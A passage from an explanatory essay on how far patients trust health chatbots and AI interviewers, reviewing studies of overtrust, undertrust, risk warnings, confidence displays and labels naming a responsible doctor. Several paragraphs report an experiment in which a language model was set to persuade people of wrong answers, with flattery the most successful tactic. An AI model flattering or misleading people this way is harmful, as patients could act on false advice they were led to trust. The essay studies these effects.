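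When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the right model 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent, so the wrong model was at least as persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A model that had been right in the first four conversations could still persuade people of a false answer in the fifth.

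Patients are usually in the position of those who got no feedback. A cold clears up after bad advice as well as good, which makes the advice look as if it worked. If errors are rare, patients may also go a long time without seeing one.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. The questions were so hard that an earlier group of students got only 47 percent right, worse than guessing, and people with no idea of the answer have some reason to defer. A health chatbot also doesn't normally have instructions to argue for falsehoods. But patients often ask a chatbot because they, too, are unsure of the answer.

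### Whether good questions make people trust the advice

None of this shows that an interview makes people more trusting. Shekar's participants read single answers, and nobody questioned them first. Jones and colleagues come closer to showing it. In one of their experiments, a conversation was considerably more persuasive than simply telling people which answer was correct. In another, people followed a language model 83 percent of the time and a human adviser 65 percent. But the model was trying to persuade people, not taking a history. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and an interviewer can also flatter people, as the model that praised students' answers did.

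The study of that model by Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that good questions earn trust. The interviewer lost information, ended some interviews early, paused too long and talked over people who had only stopped to think. No researcher could step in to fix this during the session. Yet when students explained how far they would trust such an interviewer, they gave more weight to what was at stake and to what the use of AI implied about the organization behind it. Several brought up job interviews unprompted, though none of them was applying for a job, so these were predictions. If patients think the same way, many will trust a hospital's chatbot because they trust the hospital, however well or badly the chatbot asks questions.

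In the Boston study, patients' general attitudes to AI improved after they talked with AMIE. This is the only one of these results that comes from real patients who received an interview and then an assessment. Because every patient received both, the study can't show whether the interview or the assessment made the difference.

The link from questioning to trust is therefore an inference. A direct test would give two groups the same advice, some of it wrong, and have the AI ask only one group relevant questions beforehand. If that group followed the wrong advice more often, the questions would have caused unjustified trust. The advice would have to be identical because questions normally improve advice, so some additional trust after a good interview is justified.

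### When people trust too little

Distrust does harm too, because a patient who thinks a hospital's program is useless may skip questions, type one-word answers, or ignore a correct warning to seek care. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that some people had already made up their minds, whatever the content. "I don't trust AI, and the quick push in its advancements is dangerous," one respondent wrote. Others missed a human touch or doubted that anyone would be accountable.

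Doctors may have a similar bias. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to compare the AI's answers with the doctors' answers from the website. Six who did not know the source rated the two about equally, while three who knew it rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. The groups were small and made up of different physicians, but the result suggests that some doctors would dismiss a good AI summary because of its label.

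Efforts to reduce misplaced trust can also make people trust too little. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who had read about specific risks of AI became less willing to share personal information with it. The score for willingness combined a statement about giving a name, address and phone number with one about describing a health problem. It is prudent to withhold an address from a public chatbot, but a patient who withholds a symptom from a clinic's interview may get worse care.

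*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured both errors at once. Community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, received correct and incorrect advice from chatbots that differed in how they presented themselves. The study scored calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches reliability:

calibrated trust = share of correct advice accepted − share of incorrect advice accepted

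The best result came from a chatbot presented as the health department's. Health workers accepted 90.5 percent of its correct advice and 9.1 percent of its incorrect advice, a difference of 81.4 percentage points. They rejected 25 percent of the correct advice from a chatbot presented as a friend. These percentages seem to be based on few decisions (90.5 percent could be 19 of 21), so the ranking of the chatbots may not hold up. Health workers also have some training that helps them judge advice, which patients usually lack.

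Even people with a high score can cause harm by rejecting correct advice when the AI is usually right. Suppose that 90 of 100 pieces of advice are correct and that people respond as these workers did. They would reject about nine of the ten wrong pieces and about nine of the 90 correct ones. Whether that does more good than harm depends on the advice. Nine needless refusals to drink more water would do little damage, but nine refusals to call an ambulance could be worse than following the nine wrong pieces of advice.

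### Ways of matching trust to reliability

Chatbots commonly carry a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared this warning with cards that each described a risk and showed a bad answer to a health question. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general ones. Some participants also read an explanation of why language models make such errors, which had no clear effect. Trust fell more among people who knew little about AI, who had trusted it more to begin with.

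But participants felt no surer about when to rely on AI. Their average confidence was 3.97 with the ordinary notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also did not test whether they became better at accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate its importance, which is more attention than most users would give a warning.

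In 1967 Weizenbaum replaced ELIZA with a version that exposed its misunderstandings. When asked for the area of a ball, it proposed treating the ball as a circle and waited for a yes or no. When the user said no, it proposed a sphere. AMIE similarly asks patients to correct its summary before it gives an assessment, but the Boston study didn't test AMIE without this step, so nobody knows how many errors the step prevented.

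A summary can also increase trust without improving accuracy. Zhang's students took a restatement of their own point as a sign that the model was listening, but ELIZA could restate a sentence without understanding it. It would help to ask about details the patient can check, such as the dose of a medicine, and to list what the patient has not yet told the program.

**Showing uncertainty.** Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which displaying the system's confidence helped people adjust their trust and made them less likely to rely on the system when they shouldn't. In other studies, explanations made people rely on AI more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A confidence display is useful only if the confidence is higher when the system is right. AMIE's confidence was not higher when it was right in the Boston study, so showing it to patients would have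 misled some of them.

Telling people when the AI was wrong had the clearest effect of anything that Jones and colleagues tried. A clinic could do this by showing patients the chatbot's suggestions next to the doctor's diagnosis after the visit. Patients would learn something about the chatbot, but only after they had decided what to do about its first piece of advice.

**Separating the interview from the advice.** One version of AMIE shares its diagnosis only with a supervising doctor, so patients can't trust it too much, at least until the doctor has reviewed it. They also have to wait longer for an answer. Researchers have not yet compared patients' decisions with and without this separation, and a patient tired of waiting can describe the same symptoms to a public chatbot.

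**Naming the human who is responsible.** In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were told a doctor had written them. The label had no detectable effect on trust in the less accurate answers, and people trusted answers labeled "doctor assisted by AI" no more than those labeled "AI". Only about a third of the participants saw each label, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

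The AI's answers were falsely labeled as a doctor's, and a clinic that used a doctor's name in the same way would be deceiving its patients. Using the name is honest only if that doctor reads the patients' answers, and it helps most if the clinic also tells patients when. If the doctor does not read the answers, the name gives patients more reason to believe that somebody will act on them.
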